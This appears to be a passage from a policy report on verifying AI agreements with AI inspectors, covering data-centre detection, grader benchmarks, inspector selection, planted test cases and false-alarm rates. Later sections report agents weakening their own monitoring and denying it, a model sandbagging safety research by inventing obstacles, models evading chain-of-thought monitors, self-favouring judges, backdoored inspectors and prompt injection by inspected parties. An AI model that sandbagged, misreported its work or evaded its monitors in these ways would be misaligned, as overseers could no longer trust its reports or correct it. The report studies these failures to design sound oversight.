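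If each of the first four steps is right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, all four will be right only 81 percent of the time. Matching is probably the riskiest step, because many companies have similar names and one wrong match can create a record of a data centre that does not exist. The analyst therefore needs the original permit and pictures as well as the flag.

Because the material is public, the verifying party can use any model it likes on its own machines, without the sealed chip or query budget described in earlier sections.

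### Testing a claim about a known site

Satellite images are most useful when someone has already identified the site. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained image analyst compared images of two sites with what companies and officials had said about them.

Khazna, the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete. A picture from 3 April showed that the foundations were still unfinished, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", so the pictures don't prove that it lied, but they are a good reason to doubt its later dates.

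The other was Colossus, the AI company xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Permits allowed 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra ones, and a satellite picture from October showed 12. The check worked because the permits limited the number of turbines, which are large and stand outdoors, so they could be counted from above.

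### Looking for undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing a limit on AI hardware into three jobs: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They argue that as sites get smaller, finding hidden chips fails first. The table summarises their reasons. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

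| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment visible from above | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled units | Very, since the site needs only about 2,000 square metres and few buildings under 18,500 have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Long air-cooled units on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment |
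| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | Not at all, since the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten report one measured result, from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis and assumes nobody was trying to hide the site. The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful. It calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present" and suspects that even very large data centres may look too ordinary for anyone to find without knowing where to look. Scher and Thiergart add that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

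No published study appears to measure both a detection rate and a false alarm rate for deliberately concealed sites. The false alarm rate would matter a great deal. If a country had 100,000 large industrial buildings and five of them hid a data centre, a classifier that recognised all five but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside the five correct detections.

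Other records can shorten such a list. Data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Thermal images may also show that a data centre stays at an even temperature. Neither sign is conclusive. Cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and US officials have identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A site with its own gas turbines may be partly missing from the utility's records. Someone could also put a data centre inside a plant that already uses a lot of electricity, which is why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter.

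Chip sales are a better starting point, because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips. Under the same draft agreement, chip and server makers would provide several years of sales records, and international inspectors would check samples. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That number would be an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. AI could help trace sales through resellers and subsidiaries, using records in several languages.

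Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, however. Epoch AI's catalogue of large sites, which was never meant to be complete, covers only 15 percent of the chips. If a state cheats through its own well-known companies, every chip in a secret site could have a known owner, so the hidden cluster could exceed the supposed limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Some proposed limits require finding much smaller sites. The draft agreement, as they describe it, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s. If each sustained 400 trillion calculations a second, a thousand H100s would reach the training limit in 29 days, and the site housing them could look like a supermarket from above. Satellite pictures can add little at that scale, so the verifying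 party depends on chip tracking and on people who disclose what they know.

### Twice as much cooling as declared

The site figures in this example are invented. A company declares a site with 50,000 accelerators (AI chips) that use 1.4 kilowatts each, or 70 megawatts in total. An image classifier counts the cooling units in satellite pictures, and a standard model of such equipment estimates their capacity at 140 megawatts. An AI inspector would be careless to report the 70-megawatt difference as 50,000 hidden accelerators.

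The estimate is rough. Epoch AI, which uses this method for real sites, warns that the true capacity can be as much as double or as little as half its model's estimate, depending on fan speed (quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). The 140 megawatts could therefore be anything from 70 to 280, a range that just includes the declared figure. For Colossus, the method gave 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

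Even if 140 megawatts is correct, there are several possible reasons for it.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The 1.4 kilowatts covers only the accelerator, not the processors, memory and network equipment around it | A full hardware list, or a measurement of one server |
| The owner installed spare cooling for breakdowns and heatwaves | Units that stand idle on ordinary days |
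| The owner plans to add chips later | Empty halls, planning documents, chip orders with future delivery dates |
| Ordinary servers or a neighbouring building share the cooling | A site plan and a list of tenants |
| The site holds undeclared accelerators | Chip deliveries above 50,000, or a power bill too high for the declared hardware |

Plans to expand data centres are common. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a profile of a Google data centre in Nebraska, estimates that the site now has 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and projects 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028.

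Two ordinary explanations shrink the gap considerably. If the other equipment in the servers adds 30 percent, the site must remove 91 megawatts of heat. If the owner also wants 25 percent spare capacity, the site needs about 114 megawatts of cooling. That leaves 26 megawatts unexplained, enough for about 11,500 more accelerators after allowing for the same server equipment and spare cooling. This is still a large number, but it is less than a quarter of what the careless inspector reported.

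The verifying party can begin with questions that need no cooperation, such as whether the extra cooling units ever run. Moving fans leave coloured traces in some satellite images, and Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* uses these traces to judge that one building at a site in Virginia is operating. The verifying party can also check when the units arrived, whether permits mention another phase of construction, how large the substation is, how many chips suppliers sent to the owner, and where any chips not at this site are.

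It can then ask the company what the extra units cool, which halls are empty, and how much electricity the site used in each of the past twelve months. The electricity figures are the most useful because they show how much power the site used, whereas cooling capacity only shows how much it could support. A steady draw of about 100 megawatts would fit the declaration, but 130 would be hard to explain. The figures should come from the utility if possible, since the company could alter its own records. If doubts remain, counting the accelerators requires a site visit or the kind of readings from declared hardware described earlier.

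### Reading what developers publish

AI developers also publish documents that outsiders can check. A safety framework describes the dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card reports a model's abilities, risks and test results. Some laws require further reports.

A language model can turn these documents into a list of promises, each with a deadline and the evidence that would show whether the company kept it. Suppose a framework promises safety tests before employees start using a new model. The system card dates the tests to May, but an engineer at the company mentions in a conference talk that her team was using the model in April. A person reading one document at a time could easily miss the discrepancy. The language model should report it as a question, since the engineer may have meant an earlier version.

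Judging whether a document meets a legal standard is harder. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the EU AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assess their compliance before selling them. The paper cites one estimate that an assessment can take two and a half days and another that it costs €7,500 per system.

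They had a language model write 120 extracts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, and steered about two-thirds of them towards breaking one of five articles of the Act. Three legal experts from a team of six read each extract and scored its probable compliance from 1 to 5. Ten AI models then scored the same extracts. The table compares five of them with the median expert score. The agreement figure is a version of Cohen's kappa (1 means perfect agreement) that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

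| Model | Agreement with experts | Average leniency, in points | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | −0.23 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | −0.07 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | +0.46 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 | −0.15 | 0.60 |
| o3 mini | 0.62 | +0.74 | 0.78 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were within one point of the experts' scores on 113 of the 120 extracts. But o3 mini scored 54 percent of the extracts higher than the experts did and only 2 percent lower. An inspector with that bias would miss many violations. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient, but its other results got worse.

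The experts often disagreed, and no court had yet interpreted the Act. Their agreement was 0.65 on a similar scale, and one extract about credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Two of the six experts leaned strongly in opposite directions, and without them the figure would have been 0.79. A model that agrees with the middle score has therefore matched a compromise between people who may read the law differently.

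All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The benchmark also leaves out the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which are closer to what a frontier developer has to report. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) describes a later contest, paid for by the company regenold, in which AI assistants answered questions about the Act, a different skill from deciding whether someone has complied with it.

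### Documents that agree and are still false

AIReg-Bench tests whether a model can judge if the system described in a document complies, not whether the description is true, so a model with a perfect score would still approve a well-written false document. Looking for contradictions between a company's documents doesn't solve this, because the same company writes its safety framework, system card and legal reports. It can base all of them on one false account, and language models make it easy to keep a thousand pages consistent.

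Claims should be weighed by how many independent sources support them. Five news articles that repeat one press release count as one source, so the extraction step should record where each claim originated. Specific claims are also more useful than general ones. Outsiders cannot check a company's claim that it "maintains robust testing procedures", but if the company names the evaluator and the dates of a test, the evaluator can confirm or deny those details.

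Marino and colleagues warn that developers could also tailor their reports to the AI model that grades them. They could do this without hiding instructions in the text. Suppose a company knows which model its regulator uses, and rewording a report without changing any facts shifts the score with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the company generates 100 versions, scores them all with that model and submits the best, it can expect to gain about 1.5 points, enough to raise a 3 to a 4.5 with no change to the AI system being reported on. The regulator could keep its choice of model secret or change it often, but outside evidence is a better defence because rewording a report doesn't alter physical evidence such as a gas turbine.

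### Declarations under the biological weapons convention

The treaty that bans biological weapons has a similar problem. It has no standing verification system, and the last major attempt to create one failed in 2001. Its members instead exchange voluntary yearly declarations. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to build "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the treaty.

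Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* found few details of the American plan and made its own suggestions. AI could compare declarations across languages and years, look for omissions, and flag unusual purchases or a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing. A human analyst would review each flag, and the state concerned would see the reasoning and have time to reply. The article proposes a voluntary one-year trial using declarations and public data, but offers no evidence of how accurate such a system would be. The IAEA's relevance ranking is already in daily use, but it only helps analysts decide what to read.

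According to the treaty's 2025 annual report, 113 states submitted declarations, and 74 of them restricted access to theirs. An AI system limited to public declarations could check only the other 39, so any contradictions it found would be among the states that had been most open.

AI developers would face the same perverse incentive. A 300-page system card gives an AI inspector far more chances to find an inconsistency than a three-page one, so if every flag brings bad publicity, companies will publish less. Governments could counter this by setting a minimum list of facts that every developer must disclose and treating a missing fact as a finding. They would also need to allow for developers that leave gaps because they are short of staff. The Georgetown article recommends responding with help instead of punishment when a poor country's declaration has gaps for the same reason.

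## Choosing an AI inspector and testing whether it can be trusted

A verifying party can use any model it likes to read public documents. But when the records are secret, both sides need to agree on an AI inspector before the first inspection, because one side is handing over its files and the other will act on the inspector's findings. They also need evidence that the inspector's judgement is good enough.

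### Four candidates

| Inspector | Ability | Secrecy | Likely bias | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inspected party's model | High, and familiar with the laboratory's tools | Good, since nothing leaves the building | Towards leniency | The verifying party will object |
| The verifying party's model | High | Poor, since either the records or the model must travel | Towards suspicion | The inspected party will object |
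| An openly available model | Often lower | Good on a sealed machine | Depends on who trained it | Fairly good, since both sides can study it |
| Several models, compared | Depends on the members and the voting rule | Good if all of them run on site | May cancel out, unless the models share it | Good if each side chooses a member |

The inspected party's own model is convenient, but outsiders would struggle to rule out that the company had trained it to overlook certain things.

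If the inspector is a closed model run by the verifying party, the inspected party will refuse to send its files to a rival's servers. If the verifying party installs the model at the inspected site instead, it risks letting the inspected party steal the weights of one of its best models, and it may value those weights more than the inspection. Early prototypes avoid this problem because they don't involve rival states. One by Hausenloy and Li, cited by Cankaya, uses Anthropic's Claude to interpret hardware signals.

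An open model avoids much of this problem. Both sides can download the weights, fingerprint them and compare the result with the fingerprint that the sealed machine signs when it starts. Shumailov and colleagues note that such full checks in effect restrict the parties to open models and open-source software. With a closed model, the parties can still use a fingerprint to confirm that today's model is the one they tested last month, but only its owner can study the weights.

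A matching fingerprint does not show how the model will behave, because a model trained to miss one kind of violation has a fingerprint just as valid as a sound model's. Nobody can find the fault by inspecting the weights, so both sides have to rely on tests of the model's behaviour.

Openness also helps cheaters. Shumailov and colleagues warn that an attacker with a copy of the model can prepare misleading material in private. The parties could reduce this risk by approving ten open models and drawing one at random after the laboratory has committed to its records. If the misleading material fools four of the ten, it has a 40 percent chance of passing one inspection, but only about a 3 percent chance of passing three inspections by different models. However, there may not be ten open models good enough for the job.

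### Combining several models

Suppose three models each detect 80 percent of violations and wrongly flag 5 percent of compliant records, and their errors are independent. If one flag is enough to raise an alarm, the group detects 99 percent of violations but wrongly flags 14 percent of compliant records. If two of the three must agree, it detects 90 percent and wrongly flags less than 1 percent.

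The voting rule also affects how much power each state has. A state that supplies a biased model can accuse its rival at will if one flag is enough, or block every accusation against itself if all three models must flag a violation. A two-out-of-three rule, with the third model from a neutral country, prevents either state from deciding the result alone.

The assumption that the models err independently is doubtful, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text and often on one another's outputs. If all three models miss the same 15 percent of violations, no voting rule can detect more than 85 percent.

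Cankaya's design, which releases an answer only if every party's machine produces the same one, could still use a panel. Each machine would have to run all three models and apply the same voting rule before the machines compared answers.

### The acceptance procedure

The parties could put a candidate through these steps:

1. They agree on a package that contains the model, its instructions, its settings, the tools it may use and the answers it may give. Both sides fingerprint the whole package.
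2. At the start of every inspection, the sealed machine signs the fingerprint of the package it has loaded, and both sides check it.
3. Before the inspector sees real records, it judges test records whose true answers the parties already know. Some comply with the rule and some break it.
4. During real inspections, the parties mix planted cases in with the real records. Neither the inspector nor the laboratory's staff know which ones they are.
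5. After any change to the package, even to one sentence of the instructions, the parties repeat the tests.

Cankaya also wants tests to identify typical false alarms and their causes before the system is used. Otherwise, a cheater could explain away a real violation as a known fault of the system.

Planted cases are hard to write when the verifying party can't see the laboratory's files. The verifying party could instead write instructions for altering records, such as "remove the approval from a job that an agent designed". A program inside the sealed machine would apply them to copies of records it picked at random. The verifying party would commit to its instructions beforehand and reveal them afterwards, so both sides could tell planted violations from real ones and neither could change the instructions to suit the result. Altered copies of real records should also look less like a test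 than invented records would, which matters because models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test.

### How many planted cases are enough

Let m be the inspector's miss rate, which is the share of violations it fails to flag. If its errors are independent, the chance that it catches all of n planted violations is:

**(1 − m)^n**

An inspector that misses 5 percent of violations has a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent, chance of catching all 60 planted violations. So if the inspector catches all 60, the parties can be 95 percent confident that its miss rate is below about 5 percent, but not that it is much lower. In general, if an inspector catches all n planted violations, they can be 95 percent confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n.

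| Planted violations, all caught | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the inspector misses one case, the parties need 93 cases instead of 60 to show that the miss rate is below 5 percent. They also need enough cases of each kind of violation, because an inspector could be excellent at noticing missing signatures but poor at recognising disguised research. If the 60 cases cover four kinds of violation, with 15 of each, a perfect score shows only that the miss rate for any one kind is below 18 percent.

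Evidence can build up over time. Sixty planted cases a month for a year, with no misses, would show a miss rate below about 0.4 percent. But this works only if the package stays the same, because results for an old version are weak evidence about a new one. The parties may therefore prefer to keep an older inspector with a long record instead of replacing it with every new model.

The same formula applies to false alarms. If the inspector raises no false alarms on 60 compliant records, the parties can conclude that its false alarm rate is below about 5 percent, which would still allow dozens of false accusations in a month's records. They would need about 3,000 compliant test records to show a rate below 0.1 percent, and someone has to be certain that each one is compliant.

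### Ordinary error

AI readers have caused problems in practice by making honest mistakes. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack found theirs gullible and often wrong, even though nobody appeared to be trying to mislead the AIs.

An AI inspector can make mistakes that have nothing to do with the evidence. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families compare pairs of answers to the same question, showing every pair in both orders. Across 9,312 judgements, the judge picked a different winner in 55.4 percent of cases when the order changed. For Gemma, a family of Google models, the figure was 78.8 percent. Judges choosing at random would have reversed themselves half the time, so chance alone doesn't explain this. The judges chose the answer they saw first 78 percent of the time.

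These models were from 2024, and newer ones may well be more consistent. The questions were also difficult, since two human experts agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs they labelled. But an AI inspector will have to make similar comparisons, such as between the code a researcher approved and the code that ran. The parties can test for this weakness by running each comparison both ways and recording "cannot tell" if the answer reverses.

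### Leniency towards related models

An AI inspector may judge records too leniently when its own model or a closely related one wrote them. This matters because AI agents write many of a laboratory's logs.

A judge's bias toward its own model family is easy to mismeasure. If a Qwen judge rates Qwen's answers higher, those answers may simply be better. Awuni and colleagues therefore had judges from four families assess the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0 percent support from Qwen judges and 54.4 percent from judges in the other families. Judges in all four families favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead proposes comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted reference scores for the same answers.

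Familiarity may partly explain the bias. A language model assigns a probability to each token it reads, and the judges assigned an average probability of about 50 percent to tokens in text from their own family, compared with 25 percent for text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the measured bias fell by 61 percent, but they do not claim that familiarity causes it.

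This would also explain why hiding who wrote the text helps so little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the author's identity removed only about 8 percent of the bias. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1 percent of judgements in that study, yet Qwen still ranked them higher than the other judges did. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found the same tendency in models that judge descriptions of images.

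The results of all three studies show that the choice of judges affects the verdict. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5 percent of outcomes, compared with a panel that represented every family equally. But the judges in these studies rated the quality of answers, and small preferences matter most when two answers are close, so the results don't show that an inspector would miss 3 to 8 percent more violations.

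In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to inspection. They asked ten models to rate how risky or correct an action was, either in a fresh conversation or just after the model had taken the action itself. In a programming test, a model would have rated a working patch above a failing one 99 percent of the time in a fresh conversation, but only 89 percent of the time when it rated each patch in the same reply that produced it. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve their own insecure code. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help.

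This bias came mostly from the layout of the conversation, since telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. An AI inspector that reads each record in a fresh session should therefore largely avoid it. A company's own monitors may not, because it is cheaper to ask an agent to review its work in the same conversation.

Khullar and colleagues also found that when the patches came from another model, the monitor's score stayed at 99 percent even with the risky layout. An acceptance test made up of other models' work would therefore have missed the fault. The parties should plant the same violations in two sets of logs, one from the laboratory's own agents and one from an unrelated model. If the inspector misses 3 of 150 in one set and 15 of 150 in the other, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

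### Hidden behaviour placed in training

Whoever trains a model can give it a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular signal appears. An inspector with such a backdoor might judge every ordinary record correctly but answer "compliant" whenever a record contained the signal. Planted cases offer almost no protection, because the people who write them don't know the signal, and the inspector could pass 60,000 of them as easily as 60 and still have the backdoor.

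Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already checked the model for known backdoors, but do not show how to do this reliably. Cankaya lists backdoor detection as an open problem. The automated auditor that Sheshadri and colleagues tested often missed planted faults, and a fault triggered only by a secret signal would presumably be harder to find. All of this evidence comes from models that researchers altered on purpose. There appears to be no public case of a deployed inspector with a backdoor.

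The parties can reduce the risk from a backdoor even if they can't find it. They can choose a model released before negotiations began, which is less likely to contain a backdoor aimed at the agreement. They can also use a panel of models from both sides. A backdoor one state puts in its own model should have no effect on a model trained by its rival, so a panel gives better protection than more tests on one model.

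### An inspector with aims of its own

An inspector might also mislead both sides for reasons of its own, such as protecting other AI systems from scrutiny. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that two agents doing routine engineering work at OpenAI weakened the monitoring of AI systems, and that one of them denied it when a user asked. These cases make the risk harder to dismiss, though neither involved an AI inspector and neither establishes a motive.

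OpenAI's researchers also noticed that GPT-6 Astra worked badly on safety research. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes their account. Astra added unnecessary steps, gave up on solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most sessions its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do this, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag these actions as misbehaviour. The researchers then tested Astra on matched programming tasks. It completed about 10 percent of the hidden requirements when they presented a task as safety research, and about 16 percent when they presented it as work on making AI more capable.

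Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says there is no evidence that Astra was acting strategically. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treats such tasks as dubious but avoids refusing openly. For an AI inspector, the damage could be the same either way, because the model may treat searching a laboratory's logs for violations as safety research. The parties could check for this by describing the same search in two ways, as enforcing an AI agreement and as a routine audit of records, and comparing the detection rates. They should also check the wording of their instructions, because telling Astra to be careful, as someone would naturally tell an inspector, made the gap 50 percent larger.

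The bias that Khullar and colleagues found has effects similar to those of collusion but shows no sign of a plan. They conclude that ruling out deliberate scheming is not enough to rule out such failures, and that finding one does not prove scheming.

| Failure | In real use | In constructed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Yes, including in the Hugging Face investigation | Yes |
| Leniency towards its own or related outputs | Apparently no documented case in an inspection | Yes, in many models |
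| Hidden behaviour placed in training | Apparently no public case in an inspector | Yes, in models that researchers altered |
| Aims of its own, or shielding other AI systems | Agents have weakened monitoring and worked badly on safety research, for unknown reasons | Yes, a smaller share of work completed on safety tasks |

### Manipulation by the inspected party

The inspected party supplies everything the inspector reads, so it can try to influence the verdict by prompt injection. Rowstron accepts that his system can't prevent this, because the inspector has to read a file to judge it.

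It is uncertain how often this would work against an AI inspector, and neither Rowstron nor Cankaya gives a success rate. Models seem to be improving, since OpenAI reported that Astra resists prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. But a state could rehearse attacks in private and use only those that had worked, so a model that resists 99 percent of attempts in ordinary use might still fail against the one it faces. A more useful figure would be how often a skilled and well-funded team succeeds after months of trying, which the parties would have to measure themselves.

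Rowstron relies on the signed transcript to deter manipulation, because the inspected party can't later deny supplying a misleading passage that the inspector read. The inspected party also has to plant any such passage before it knows the inspector's questions, and the verifying party can ask questions designed to uncover it.

But a transcript doesn't stop the manipulation from working or alert anyone to it. The verifying party sees only the short answers, so if a planted passage produces a false "compliant", no one may ever have a reason to read the transcript. A company might fear that a court would later order it to hand over the transcript, but a state has less to fear from courts. An agreement could require a different model to reread every transcript inside the sealed machine and report whether it contains text aimed at an AI reader. It could also make planting such text a violation,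 whether or not it worked.

### Whether a weaker model can oversee a stronger one

The inspector will often be less capable than the agents whose work it reads, because the two states may only be able to agree on a year-old open model. Sceptics argue that a more capable agent will be able to hide things from the inspector.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the problem with games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which chess uses. If the overseer's rating in a game is D points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is:

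**1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))**

A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues also gave each model a general rating, based on which chatbots people prefer, and worked out how general ability affects skill at each game. They then calculated how often a chain of oversight would succeed if the first model's general rating was 400 points below the last one's. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then helps to check the next.

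| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These figures are discouraging, but they are not detection rates for an AI inspector. The games were simple, the models are now old, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from falsifying a laboratory's records. The details are more encouraging than the totals. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because their working backdoors were more likely to get past the overseer. In Debate, greater strength helped judges but gave debaters almost no advantage. An inspection could borrow this format by having one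 strong model argue that a record breaks the rule, another argue that it doesn't, and a weaker trusted model decide. But Engels and colleagues assume that the debaters oppose each other, and advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Astra and the monitors that read its reasoning

AI companies' monitors can read an agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought). OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) showed that reading it could expose misbehaviour, because models often stated their intentions plainly. It also found that penalising models for suspicious reasoning taught them to hide their intentions but didn't stop most of the misbehaviour.

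The method depends on models being unable to control what they write in their reasoning. This was largely true in early 2026. In *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, Shivam reported on a study in which 13 models followed instructions to alter their reasoning in only 0.1 to 15.4 percent of cases. According to Financial Express, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 percent of cases on reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning.

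In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that models of Astra's class "could evade our CoT monitors under adversarial conditions". It said the evidence came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade monitoring. It had seen no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and it found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. Still, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak wrote that chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading the monitors in some tests.

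Sceptics would be partly right to cite this as evidence that oversight is falling behind. But the main difficulty is unwritten reasoning, which even a brilliant inspector can't read, rather than weak monitors. This gives an AI inspector another reason to put more weight on what agents did than on what they wrote. Doing so makes it harder to judge the purpose of an experiment, which agents often reveal most clearly in their reasoning.

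### When checking is easier than doing

The usual reply to sceptics is that checking can be much easier than doing. A beginner can confirm that a chess position is checkmate even if it took a grandmaster to reach it. Likewise, an inspector that couldn't have designed an experiment can still see that nobody approved it.

Whether this works depends on the question. Under the rule on human approval, ordinary software can settle some questions, such as whether a signature came before the job. For these, it hardly matters how capable the inspected agent is, provided it can't forge signatures or alter the records.

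Deciding whether a job was AI research is different because no single piece of evidence settles it. A capable agent could write an experiment that looks like maintenance, and the inspector might have to understand the code nearly as well as the agent does to see its purpose.

A check that is easy in principle may still be too hard for a particular model. Shumailov and colleagues found that a Google model usually failed to check the colouring of a network correctly.

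The parties can test how much the gap in ability matters for each question by keeping the inspector the same and having progressively stronger models disguise violations in test records. If the inspector catches 90 percent of the violations disguised by the weakest model and 87 percent of those disguised by the strongest, checking is probably easy enough for it. If its detection rate falls from 90 to 40 percent, the parties need a better inspector or different evidence. The strongest model in the test should match the laboratory's best, so the laboratory would have to lend it. That model might put little effort into the task, as Astra did with safety research, which would make the inspector look better than it is.

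An agreement can also make checking easier by requiring the laboratory to explain every research job plainly and treating any job the inspector can't follow as unapproved until someone clarifies it. A weaker inspector would then only have to recognise when it doesn't understand something, though models are not always good at this. The rule would also burden honest laboratories, since their best work may be the hardest to follow.

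### Who checks the inspector

Using a second AI model to check the inspector raises the same doubts about the second model, so people eventually have to look at the evidence themselves. This is fairly simple inside one country, where embedded evaluators can read a random sample of the records the inspector cleared and see whether they agree with its decisions.

Between rival states, the verifying party cannot check the inspector's verdicts against the records, because only people who work for the inspected party are allowed to read them. The verifying party can still test the inspector on its own laboratories' records, which is one of the best reasons to choose an open model. It knows the truth about those records and can use thousands of them without permission. The results will carry over only as far as the two countries' laboratories keep similar records, so some planted cases at the inspected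 site are still necessary.

The parties should also decide in advance what happens when the inspector misses a planted case. One miss among several hundred may be within the error rate they accepted. If it misses more, they could suspend it and have a different model reread everything the suspended inspector has cleared since its last good test result. This is possible only if the laboratory is required to keep the committed records long enough and the parties have a second inspector that has already passed the same tests.

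## From an AI inspector's finding to a decision

An inspector that has passed all its tests will still flag some compliant records, and these can outnumber the real violations it finds. A flag is therefore a reason to look again, and the parties need to agree beforehand on how to get from a flag to a decision.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose an AI inspector reads 3,000 randomly sampled records, and one record in 1,000 breaks the rule. On average, the sample contains three violations. If the inspector detects 50 percent of violations, it flags an average of 1.5 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 2,997 compliant records, it raises about 30 false alarms, so only about one flag in 20 is a real violation.

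Let f be the share of records that break the rule, s the detection rate and a the false alarm rate. The share of flags that are real violations is:

**f·s ÷ (f·s + (1 − f)·a)**

Reading more records increases the number of true and false flags in the same proportion, because the number of records does not appear in the formula.

A second check greatly improves the proportion if its errors are independent of the first inspector's. The table assumes the second check has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

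| Stage | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inspector | 1.5 | 30 | 5% |
| After an independent second check | 1.35 | 0.3 | 82% |
| After a second check that repeats half of the first inspector's false alarms | 1.35 | 15 | 8% |

The independent check only slightly reduces the chance of catching at least one violation, from 78 to 74 percent. But a laboratory that broke no rules would still have about a 26 percent chance per audit of a false flag surviving both checks. With monthly audits, it could expect three or four such flags a year.

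### Why a related model is a poor second opinion

The second check is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined shared mistakes in more than 350 models. In one set of questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong would pick the same answer a third of the time by chance, but on average they did so 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design tended to share more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they were from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

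Adding more models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, so the vote rejected an available right answer on about 14 percent of them.

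Both studies used multiple-choice questions and measured whether models that were wrong gave the same wrong answer. The studies don't show how often a second inspector would confirm a false alarm, so the 50 percent in the table is only an assumption. The parties can measure the real figure by running both inspectors on 10,000 records known to be compliant. If the first inspector flags 100 of them, a second inspector that flags only one of those 100 is worth having, while one that flags 50 repeats half of the false alarms and is much less useful.

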